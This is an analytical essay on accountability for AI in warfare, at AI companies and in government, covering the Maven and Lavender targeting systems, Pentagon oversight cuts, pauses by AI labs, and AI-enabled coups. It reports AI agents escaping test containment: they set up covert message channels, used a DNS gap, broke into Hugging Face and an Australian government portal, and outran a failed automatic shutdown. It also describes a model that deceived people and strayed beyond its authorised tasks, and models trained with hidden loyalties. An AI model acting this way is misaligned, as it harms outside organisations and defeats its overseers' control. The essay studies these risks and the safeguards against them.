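Preparing a target list early gives people more time to check it, but a building that was military when an analyst examined it may have a different use by the day of the attack. At Minab, it may be more useful to ask when somebody last confirmed what the building was.

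The military's goals for Maven are more informative about review time because they specify a pace. The exercise mentioned earlier led to a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 soldiers divided them equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Some of those decisions may be routine, and a goal from an exercise does not show what happened in Iran. But Cooper has said that work which used to take hours or days now takes seconds.

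Speed may also have mattered more after the first day, since the military had presumably prepared fewer of the later targets before the war. By the end of the first month, the number of targets struck had reached 13,000, an average of over 400 a day after the opening attack. In March, Noah Sylvia of the British defence think tank RUSI said in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that commanders faced "greater pressure to create targets more quickly".

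By July, Cooper had reportedly told his superiors that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of strikes for military victory. Better targeting does not help much if destroying the targets does not achieve the aim of the war.

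### Lavender and the 20-second check

Lavender was used to identify people, rather than buildings, as targets. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published testimony about Lavender from six Israeli intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine*. According to *Virtual Intelligence and the Kill Chain*, by the blogger chorrocks, the system analysed surveillance data on nearly all of Gaza's 2.3 million people and rated how likely each person was to be a militant. At its peak, it listed about 37,000 men as suspects.

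One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day, and "had zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp". *+972* also reported that the army had checked a sample by hand and found Lavender wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the men on it had no meaningful connection to a militant group.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. The army and the officers agree that a person had to check each name, but disagree about how thorough the checks were. The army's rules cannot resolve this disagreement, because the officers say that people followed them only superficially. Sania and colleagues, who include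 Lavender among their six systems, also found that military systems often have no formal oversight.

If the officers' figures are right, a lack of time does not fully explain the short checks. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At ten minutes each, the checks would take about 6,200 hours, which 20 officers could finish in eight weeks. An army with the resources to bomb thousands of homes could probably have checked more carefully, although it may have needed those officers elsewhere, and ten minutes might not be enough to establish who somebody is.

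#### What perfect identification would leave out

A more accurate Lavender would have wrongly listed fewer men, but it would not necessarily have protected the people around the men it did list. According to the officers, the army often bombed suspects at home, and early in the war it was willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior militant. The army says it weighs the expected civilian harm for each target individually.

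Suppose an army bombs 100 homes to kill 100 men, ten of whom are not militants, and each strike also kills five civilians besides the target. The strikes kill 510 civilians. With perfect identification, the army would cancel ten of those strikes, saving 60 people and leaving 450 civilians dead. If it used the spare bombs on ten more militants at home, 500 civilians would die, only ten fewer than the original 510.

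Almost all the civilian deaths in this example depend on commanders' decisions about where to attack and how many bystanders they accept killing. Lavender's reported error rate excludes bystander deaths, so an army could halve that rate while killing more civilians.

### What happened to the people who were meant to check

In 2022, the Pentagon adopted a plan for reducing civilian deaths that called for mapping civilians' locations in real time and analysing the risks of an attack in advance. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, before the war in Iran. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the administration also let lower-ranking officers authorise lethal force and widened the categories of permitted targets. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of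 civilians harmed over the following year. Some may have been defending their own work, but the programme was designed to look for the kind of error reported at Minab.

Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one, according to Sharon Zhang's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (2026).

The Pentagon also neglected the office that is supposed to make its AI safe and trustworthy. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported in October 2026 that the department had authorised ten positions for its Responsible AI programme and had filled only three by February. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) summarises the other findings:

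- A council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. It still has no charter saying who does what or how often it should meet.
- By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete.
- The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said that suppliers did not reveal enough about their models.

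The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, which were to write a charter for the council and to deal with the staff shortage. But officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. Most of the ten military bodies that GAO surveyed had at least taken steps to set up their own oversight. GAO did not examine whether more staff would have prevented any particular strike.

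Over the same period, the Pentagon's ambitions for AI grew. Its January 2026 strategy called for an "AI first" force and defined responsible AI as using models without company restrictions that might limit lawful military uses. Such restrictions were the issue in its dispute with Anthropic. In March, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", giving it long-term status. But according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), no rule requires a pause or an independent audit after a strike causes grave civilian harm.

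### When better identification can spare civilians

People also make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Some crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's computer records showed it climbing. Software that flagged this discrepancy might have saved the passengers.

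Minab gives a similar reason for hope. A system that looked up every proposed target online and compared it with recent images would have had a good chance of detecting a school. Today's language models can do such searches quickly, even for a thousand sites. Palantir now includes civilian protection in its sales pitch, as TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes.

These examples show that better identification could save lives, but evidence that it has done so is scarce. The closest thing to a comparison comes from Somalia, where American forces started using Maven in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures from Shabibi's investigation:

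| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to the United States | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes, and about 19 from the increase in deaths per strike.

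The figures do not show that Maven caused either increase. Shortly before it arrived, the Trump administration relaxed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The public also does not know which strikes used Maven. The early models were poor, with accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and difficult conditions, so these results are weak evidence of what a system from 2026 could do.

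But even with a good system, an army that makes 2.4 times as many strikes, as in Somalia, has to cut civilian deaths per strike by 58% to keep the total the same. Better identification therefore saves lives overall only if commanders do not use the time it frees to attack many more doubtful targets.

It also has to identify civilians as well as enemies, using current information, and someone must have the authority and time to cancel a strike when it finds them. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features, "so they don't get them". In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing routines can spread those assumptions faster. He thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results, because an army that doesn't count the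 civilians it kills can't learn whether its tools are helping.

Central Command has started using AI to verify intelligence before strikes, which could catch an outdated file like the one reportedly behind the attack on Minab. But by July, only one person remained on its civilian-harm team to investigate errors the AI missed.

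## Who can inspect or refuse: AI companies and the US government

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, could not say what Claude had done at Minab, because the Pentagon controls the records of how its officers use the model. The Pentagon relies on software that only Anthropic can examine in full. Each can keep outsiders from seeing the part of the system it controls.

The agencies and insurers in the earlier cases were mostly customers for the technology. AI companies and governments also decide what the most capable systems may do and who may inspect them. How far anyone can hold these companies and governments to account depends on who finds out about a failure, who can stop it and who suffers the consequences.

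### Models that left their test environments

AI companies have models more capable than the ones they sell. Customers and academics can test a product, but only a company's staff and the people they invite can test an unreleased model. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into another company's systems.

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the agents found that they could write files to an internal service that supplied software components. They used it to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

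*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) relays the findings of a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI rebuilt the service and wiped the message board, the agents made a new one within days of the tests restarting.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet and entered real organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic published what it found, but it might not have looked without a rival's disclosure.

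The organisations that the agents broke into had not agreed to take part in a test, and some learned of the break-ins late. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June, and that the authorities learned of it only in September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records. That same month, its head of global affairs argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that the law should require companies to give "prompt written notice" when their models break into someone else's systems.

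### The September pause

On September 20, during a training task that involved searching for information, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. It used the gap to send a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

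The question itself seems to have done no harm, but OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and decided not to resume training the model involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had already announced a two-week pause of some training in August, after the Hugging Face breach and early signs that the company's next model might be dangerously good at hacking.

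OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's new safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access and behind three layers of barriers, and has teams of its strongest models look for ways through them. A central system called the Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, whatever program the researcher is running.

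Those 35 seconds start when someone gives the order. On September 20 an employee knew about the alert within 18 minutes. If the Control Room had existed and that person had ordered a halt at once, the episode would have lasted less than 19 minutes instead of more than two and a half hours. If the person had spent two hours working out whether the alert was serious, the faster switch would have saved much less time. OpenAI has also connected its monitors to an automatic stop, so that nobody has to make that decision, but a mechanism of that kind failed in September.

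More capable AI both contributes to this problem and helps address it. A weaker model would probably not have found the gap, but people could not monitor thousands of agents at once without AI. OpenAI's strongest models may also find holes that its engineers would miss. The repair view predicts this sort of improvement where an institution wants to find its own errors. OpenAI had good reason to, because its agents had damaged its own systems too.

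OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported on September 28. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

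### Is self-restraint a form of accountability?

Unlike Human Services under Robodebt, OpenAI chose to make a real sacrifice to avoid harming other people when it shelved the model. That decision is evidence against the view that companies release whatever will sell. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself. If it had judged differently, outsiders might never have known that the model had failed.

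Bovens's definition requires a forum that can question the company and impose consequences. OpenAI's internal arrangements have some of this structure. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 safety policy that the company has been rewriting since August, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards. Executives accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Any employee can propose making an incident public, and if people disagree, the advisory group decides. These checks could catch an executive who ignores the rules. They offer much less to Hugging Face or the Australian government, which have no part in these decisions.

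Rosenbacke and colleagues say that a convincing answer to "who can say no?" must include a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. OpenAI has a dated policy and a 35-second limit, and it has carried out two pauses. But it relies on committees, and an outsider who disagrees with them cannot stop a training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that even a complete record of decisions gives only "answerability" unless it can lead to correction or punishment.

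Outside pressure may still have contributed to OpenAI's pause. By September, the US Senate was investigating the Hugging Face breach, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own reports on it. In Amsterdam, Groot Wassink cancelled Smart Check partly because he expected to have to defend it in public. OpenAI's executives may have reasoned similarly, in which case the pause was partly due to accountability. This is hard to tell from outside, and it matters most when public attention fades, because restraint that depends on outside pressure may then weaken.

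OpenAI does not claim that its own rules are enough. Lehane wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and asked Congress for mandatory requirements and independent checks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to proceed) an aspiration the company is still working towards.

To be independent, though, assessors need to be paid by someone other than the companies they assess. Dudley (2026) reports in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* that the US government relies on outside assessors to verify the security of cloud services, and that the companies they assess pay them. An assessor who depends on a company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient, as the Chinese monitoring firms did once cities began hiring them for other work.

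### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, even if its competitors didn't pause. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment from its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to improve safety while others carried on with weaker protections. Under the new policy, Anthropic's decision to hold back depends largely on whether it is ahead of its competitors and how good their protections are.

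Companies have a serious argument against pausing alone, because a pause by the most careful company does not slow the least careful one. But every company can make this argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies more reason to loosen their commitments. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that by July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause alone. Its reviewers accused them of "moving goalposts".

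OpenAI's pauses count somewhat against Anthropic's argument. OpenAI stopped some or all of its most advanced training twice in about two months and still released a new model in November, so a short pause does not seem to ruin a company. A year-long pause while competitors continued might have very different results.

A promise also does little to constrain a company that can withdraw it as soon as it becomes expensive. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic never made clear how it would decide to stop scaling up its models. The essay also calls the company's board, and the trust that appoints some of its directors, weak and open to investors' influence. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to the policy for a different reason, arguing that Anthropic has always worried too much about future catastrophes and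 too little about present harms, such as everyday chatbot errors.

#### The statement before the share sale

On November 18 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists signatories who rarely agree about AI, including safety researchers, critics of the industry's ethics and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the economist Oliver Hart and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig signed. Some other signatories, including a co-founder of xAI, have connections to rival companies.

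The central charge in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) is about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Anthropic warns that this could concentrate power and escape human control, but according to the statement it "races to build it first". The statement's organisers contrast the company's safety branding with what they call a reckless attempt to consolidate power. They also object to the withdrawn pledge, and accuse Anthropic of pitching self-improvement to investors and lobbying to weaken safety bills.

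Anthropic had already responded to the main charge in its February policy, arguing that stopping alone could leave the field to less careful developers. In September, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. As a first step, he promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's systems at the same level as employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. If both companies keep that promise, outsiders will be able to find problems before release. That would be a large improvement, although access alone gives them no power to stop anything. A joint slowdown also has legal risks. According to TechSpot, Altman's support for Amodei's proposal has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

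Companies that want to slow down together therefore need a government to require it, or at least allow it. Anthropic has also taken on obligations that depend on growth. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A long pause would leave the company paying for machines it was not using to build its next product.

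Anthropic's shares began trading the day after the statement appeared. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, write that the sale raised more than $81 billion, a record, and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. They also report that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, though they work for CAIS and are not neutral. The criticism did not stop the sale, but it may still have harmed the company. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Anthropic as losing allies who helped build it, and researchers who leave are hard to replace.

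A stock-market listing also makes an AI company answerable to investors, who can sue if it misleads them about its risks. But shareholders are owners who want their money to grow. If an escaped model damages a hospital's records, the hospital may want the company to pause for a year, and the shareholders may not.

### Europe's powers and the research exemption

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. Losing access to the market could hurt more, because the company could not regain it just by paying a fine.

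The Commission has begun looking into the escaped agents. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Bloomberg reported, via Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

Some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mainly on a model that OpenAI did not plan to release. On a broad reading of the exemption, the Commission could punish a company for a flawed product but not for losing control of a more capable model in its laboratory.

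The Act's exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were real-world systems. OpenAI could reply that it had designed a sealed test and never intended to try the agents on anyone else's systems. Under that reading, a company would have fewer legal duties when its containment fails than when it openly runs a trial outside the laboratory. A court may eventually have to choose between the two readings.

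Companies already treat legal duties and their own safety rules separately. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to meet the AI Act, depends on legal thresholds for how much computing is used to train a model, while its voluntary Preparedness Framework does not. These thresholds become less useful as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. Private lawsuits may fill part of the gap. Hiscott and Hendrycks report new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control, and a judge could order a company to hand over internal records, as happened to UnitedHealth.

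### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government is a customer of AI companies and could also regulate them. Anthropic sold Claude to the Pentagon on terms that prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 it told Anthropic to drop the limits, and Anthropic refused.

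At the end of that month, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law. Neither was a final ruling on who was right. In July, the Future of Life Institute still described Anthropic as having limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

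The government's case rests on democracy. Voters elect the president and Congress, not Amodei. A company that decides which lawful operations the army may carry out is using a private contract to override decisions that belong to public officials. A commander also needs to know that a tool will work in an emergency, without the supplier objecting halfway through. The French AI company Mistral made a related complaint about its competitors in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), warning of "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else.

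Anthropic's defenders can point out that "lawful" is a weak limit when the law predates the technology. Legislators had little need to forbid watching millions of people when no agency could hire enough analysts to do it. AI removes that obstacle, but a supplier's refusal can limit such surveillance until Congress acts. Any business may also decline to sell something it considers dangerous. The government can then choose another supplier, but the supply-chain label went further by threatening Anthropic's business with other military contractors.

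Refusal is a fragile check, however. The Pentagon can go to a company with fewer objections, or download a model whose weights are public, in which case no supplier can refuse. Anthropic can also drop the limits that protect citizens, who have no right to make it keep them. It withdrew its promise to pause in the same month that it held out against the Pentagon.

The limits also did not rule out Claude's reported use in Maven, where a person approves each strike. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including the reported link to Minab. A supplier that cannot see how the military uses its model on classified systems will struggle to tell whether the military has kept to the contract.

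For these reasons Anthropic's refusal seems useful but a poor substitute for public rules. The Pentagon has a good argument that elected officials should set the limits. But it weakened that argument by cutting the staff who look for civilian harm and withholding its findings on Minab, because the officials who promise to obey the law also control most of the evidence that would show whether they do. Congress could write limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law and give an inspector access to the records, so that neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon would be left to police itself.

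#### Stopping a release

The government can also refuse a company. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on June 9, and within days the government ordered the company to restrict it. The government had lifted the restrictions by early July. This case is an exception to Rosenbacke and colleagues' general rule that outsiders can warn a laboratory but cannot stop it.

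Whether such a power makes AI safer depends on how officials use it. They could hold back a dangerous model, or delay the products of a company that has annoyed them. The order may have been unrelated to the Pentagon dispute, but a company that knows the government can block its main product has a reason to give way on other things. Published criteria and a quick appeal to a court would make abuse harder, but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported in August that the White House had decided not to release its AI framework to the public.

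### The DOGE records

The federal government also holds the data that would make AI surveillance powerful. In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, gained access to computer systems across the government. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) tried to find out which systems DOGE staff had accessed and whether they had followed the security rules.

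*Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that GAO reviewed six agencies, two of which disputed its authority to investigate. Without the records agencies withheld, GAO could not fully establish whether DOGE had followed the rules.

The agencies may have had legal grounds for their objections, and GAO's finding is not evidence that anyone misused the data. But people whose tax or medical records DOGE copied improperly would probably never find out, so they would have almost no chance of challenging it successfully. An auditor is supposed to check the records on behalf of people who can't. In Australia, the Ombudsman cleared Robodebt after officials withheld legal advice. GAO at least reported that it lacked the records, so it did not give DOGE's defenders a favourable report to quote.

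Better AI makes such access more valuable because a language model can do the work of searching and connecting files that once took many analysts. The same models could help an auditor read the access logs and reconstruct what DOGE staff did, if agencies handed over the logs.

GAO can report to Congress and go to court for records, but it cannot punish an agency. Democrats, who take control of both houses in January 2027, could subpoena the records or attach conditions to the agencies' budgets. Dudley reports that DOGE's early targets also included the small federal office that checks the security of cloud services, which agencies increasingly use to run their AI.

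## If machines replace soldiers and officials

Congress can subpoena the DOGE records, but it relies on officials, marshals and judges to carry out its orders. Arrest warrants, tax demands and election results also depend on people to enforce them. A government that wants to defy a court needs people too, and some of them may refuse. If AI could do their work, the government would not need their cooperation.

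### The argument from dependence

The most extreme version of the power-shift view rests on five premises:

1. Rulers need many people to work, pay taxes, run offices and fight.
2. These people can refuse, or threaten to, so rulers make concessions to keep their cooperation. This gives people some power even where there are no elections.
3. AI systems and robots could become able to do nearly all of this work.
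4. Rulers would have strong reasons to use them, including lower costs and competition from other states.
5. A person whose help the ruler doesn't need gains nothing by refusing it.

If all five are true, most people would lose their power over rulers. Their legal rights would last only as long as whoever controlled the machines chose to respect them. In the worked model, q would fall towards zero for every kind of decision at once, even if no law changed, because an institution loses nothing from a court ruling that nobody enforces.

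*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, replies that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. People will keep those legal rights, but an election removes a president only if officials count the votes honestly and soldiers obey the winner, so the power to vote a president out depends on the first premise.

### Three ways it could happen

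*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their leverage over institutions without anyone intending it. People keep institutions on their side explicitly, through votes, strikes and boycotts. They also do so implicitly, which is easy to overlook. An economy that depends on human labour has to pay people, and a state that depends on their taxes has to keep them productive. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century. A company that replaces them with AI saves money, and a state that refuses to replace them may fall behind its rivals, so each step makes sense to whoever takes it, even though it reduces people's leverage.

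Kulveit and colleagues also think that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, an obvious remedy if wages collapse, could backfire. The state could threaten to stop the payments, and citizens, who would no longer fund it, would have no taxes to withhold. In the milder outcome they describe, people are rich and safe and elections continue, but the results make little difference. In the worst, people cannot get food or energy because machines outbid them.

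Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, are concerned with people who seize power deliberately. They describe three mechanisms:

- **AI loyal to its controller.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with systems that obey one person, and then gives orders that the old staff would have refused.
- **Hidden loyalties.** Someone at an AI company secretly trains a model to serve them. The model passes its tests, the army installs it, and nobody else knows whom it will obey in a crisis. If the company uses that model to build the next one, the loyalty could pass to its successors.
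- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. They can plan with the equivalent of a huge expert staff, none of whom will talk to a journalist.

In the second mechanism, unlike the others, the person who appears to control the machines may be a victim. For example, a president could order an army of seemingly loyal machines into the streets and find that they obey an engineer instead.

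Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, add that the state could become too weak. They draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that freedom survives in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of decisions, could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. The result could be a "despotic Leviathan", a state that watches and controls everyone, or an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses its authority to companies or other groups with better AI than the state has. The second outcome would not restore accountability, because people harmed by a company would get little help from a court that could not make the company comply.

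### Moscow, August 1991

In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson begins with the point that plotters without AI need a great deal of help. The Soviet coup, for example, failed when that help did not come.

On August 18, 1991, a group of senior Soviet officials cut off President Mikhail Gorbachev's telephones at his holiday home in Crimea. The group included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB security service, so they formally commanded nearly every armed person in the country. The next morning they announced a state of emergency and sent hundreds of tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and called for a general strike. Tens of thousands of people came to protect the building, and some tank crews changed sides.

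The plotters prepared to storm the parliament in the early hours of August 21. The KGB's Alpha Group, an elite commando unit, was to lead the assault, followed by paratroopers and interior ministry troops. Alpha's officers saw the crowd, concluded that they would have to kill a great many people, and refused to go. Commanders of other units stalled or kept their men away. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby, but the assault did not take place. Later that day the defence minister ordered the troops out of Moscow, and the coup collapsed.

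Participants disagree about who refused first, and about whether anyone ever gave Alpha a final order. The plotters were also hesitant, and did not arrest Yeltsin when they had the chance. But the main obstacle to an order to attack was that the officers expected to carry it out could see the crowd and talk to one another. Robots would have removed that obstacle, though they would not have made the plotters more decisive.

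### How many people have to obey

Suppose a coup needs 500 people, each with a 99% chance of obeying. If they decide independently and a single refusal is enough to stop the coup, its chance of success is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If machines reduce the number of people needed to 20, the chance rises to about 82%, even though each person is as likely to refuse as before.

The reduction is not far-fetched. In the exercise with the Maven targeting system, 20 soldiers did work that had taken 2,000.

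But the calculation depends on two assumptions that are usually false. The first is that every person is essential. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and his army took part in the killings that June.

It also assumes that people refuse independently. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers in a coup mostly try to end up on the side that the other officers will join. One refusal then makes the next more likely, and so does one act of obedience. Suppose that in 95% of coups everyone expects the plotters to win and obeys, while in the other 5% doubt spreads and each person obeys with probability 0.8. The average person still obeys 99% of the time, but the plotters' chances are very different:

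| | All 500 must obey | All 20 must obey | Any 450 of the 500 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide independently | 0.7% | 82% | almost 100% |
| Doubt spreads, or doesn't | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Replacing people with machines makes an enormous difference in the top row if every person is essential, but almost none in the bottom row. The last column is probably the most realistic, because plotters can usually manage without a few people. In that column, only shared refusals stop a coup, not scattered ones.

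Soldiers and officials protect the public less through their numbers than through their ability to refuse orders together. Machines would weaken that protection, since twenty technicians in a guarded building are easier to select, pay and watch than several divisions of conscripts with families in the crowd. But in a country where soldiers already expect everyone else to obey, the loss of protection would be proportionally smaller than the drop from 500 people to 20.

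### Needed but powerless

The second premise, that being needed gives people power, has some support. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers conceded rights partly because they needed taxes and soldiers for their wars. They also point to South Korea and Taiwan, where governments educated their people for economic reasons and faced successful demands for democracy two generations later.

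Other cases don't fit. Slave owners in the American South depended on enslaved people for their way of life and gave them no political rights. In Qatar, foreigners make up more than nine-tenths of the workforce, but a foreigner who organises a strike risks deportation. In both cases, the rulers need the group but can punish or replace any one member. Being needed helps people only if they can withhold their work together and survive the response.

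Kulveit and colleagues cite Agustina Paglayan for the idea that governments built schools because they depended on their citizens. But Paglayan's 2022 article argues that governments often did so after outbreaks of mass violence, to teach children to obey. That is still a form of dependence, but these governments used schooling to get obedience, rather than providing it as a benefit people had forced them to give.

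States that come to depend less on their people do not always take away their rights. Missiles and precision weapons have made mass armies less useful since the middle of the twentieth century. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, and many European countries followed. None of these countries took the vote away from the young men they no longer needed to conscript. They still needed those men as workers and taxpayers, so this is only a partial test, but it suggests that political rights can outlast one of the needs that helped create them.

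### What oil wealth shows

Oil-funded states provide the best available test of what happens when a state stops needing its citizens' taxes. A government that lives on oil revenue, which political scientists call a rentier state, can pay its soldiers and officials without taxing anyone, much as a future government might live on taxes from AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues make this comparison. *Position* (2026) also makes it, and concludes that governments should tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after people.

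Michael Ross studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and other differences. Oil governments taxed lightly and spent freely, which seemed to reduce people's demand for a say in how they were governed. These governments also spent more on security forces.

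But countries with oil may differ from those without it in ways that such comparisons miss. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo addressed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by following countries over time, in some cases back to 1800. If oil causes autocracy, a country should become less democratic, or fall behind similar countries in democracy, as its oil income grows. They found no such effect, and some of their estimates suggested that resources helped democracy.

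Jørgen Andersen and Ross re-examined the same data in 2014 and argued that looking at the whole period hid a change in oil's effect. Before the 1970s, foreign companies took most of the profit from oil. Then many governments nationalised their oil industries and kept the money. From about 1980 onwards, they found, dictatorships with more oil were less likely to become democracies. The explanation is plausible and fits the argument about AI, because both depend on whether the ruler gets the revenue. But Andersen and Ross proposed the turning point after seeing that the longer record showed no effect, so their result is less convincing than if they had predicted it.

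*Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015), by Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes, suggests that oil protects dictators mainly from other members of the elite. It found that when a dictatorship's oil income rose, rival groups became less likely to overthrow it and install their own dictatorship, but it found no clear effect on the chance of democracy. Oil money also went into military spending, which may have kept officers content. These rulers needed taxpayers less, but they still paid for soldiers' loyalty.

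Together, the studies modestly support the idea that independent revenue helps existing autocrats survive, but they give little reason to expect that it destroys established democracies. Norway was already a stable democracy when it began producing oil in 1971 and has remained one.

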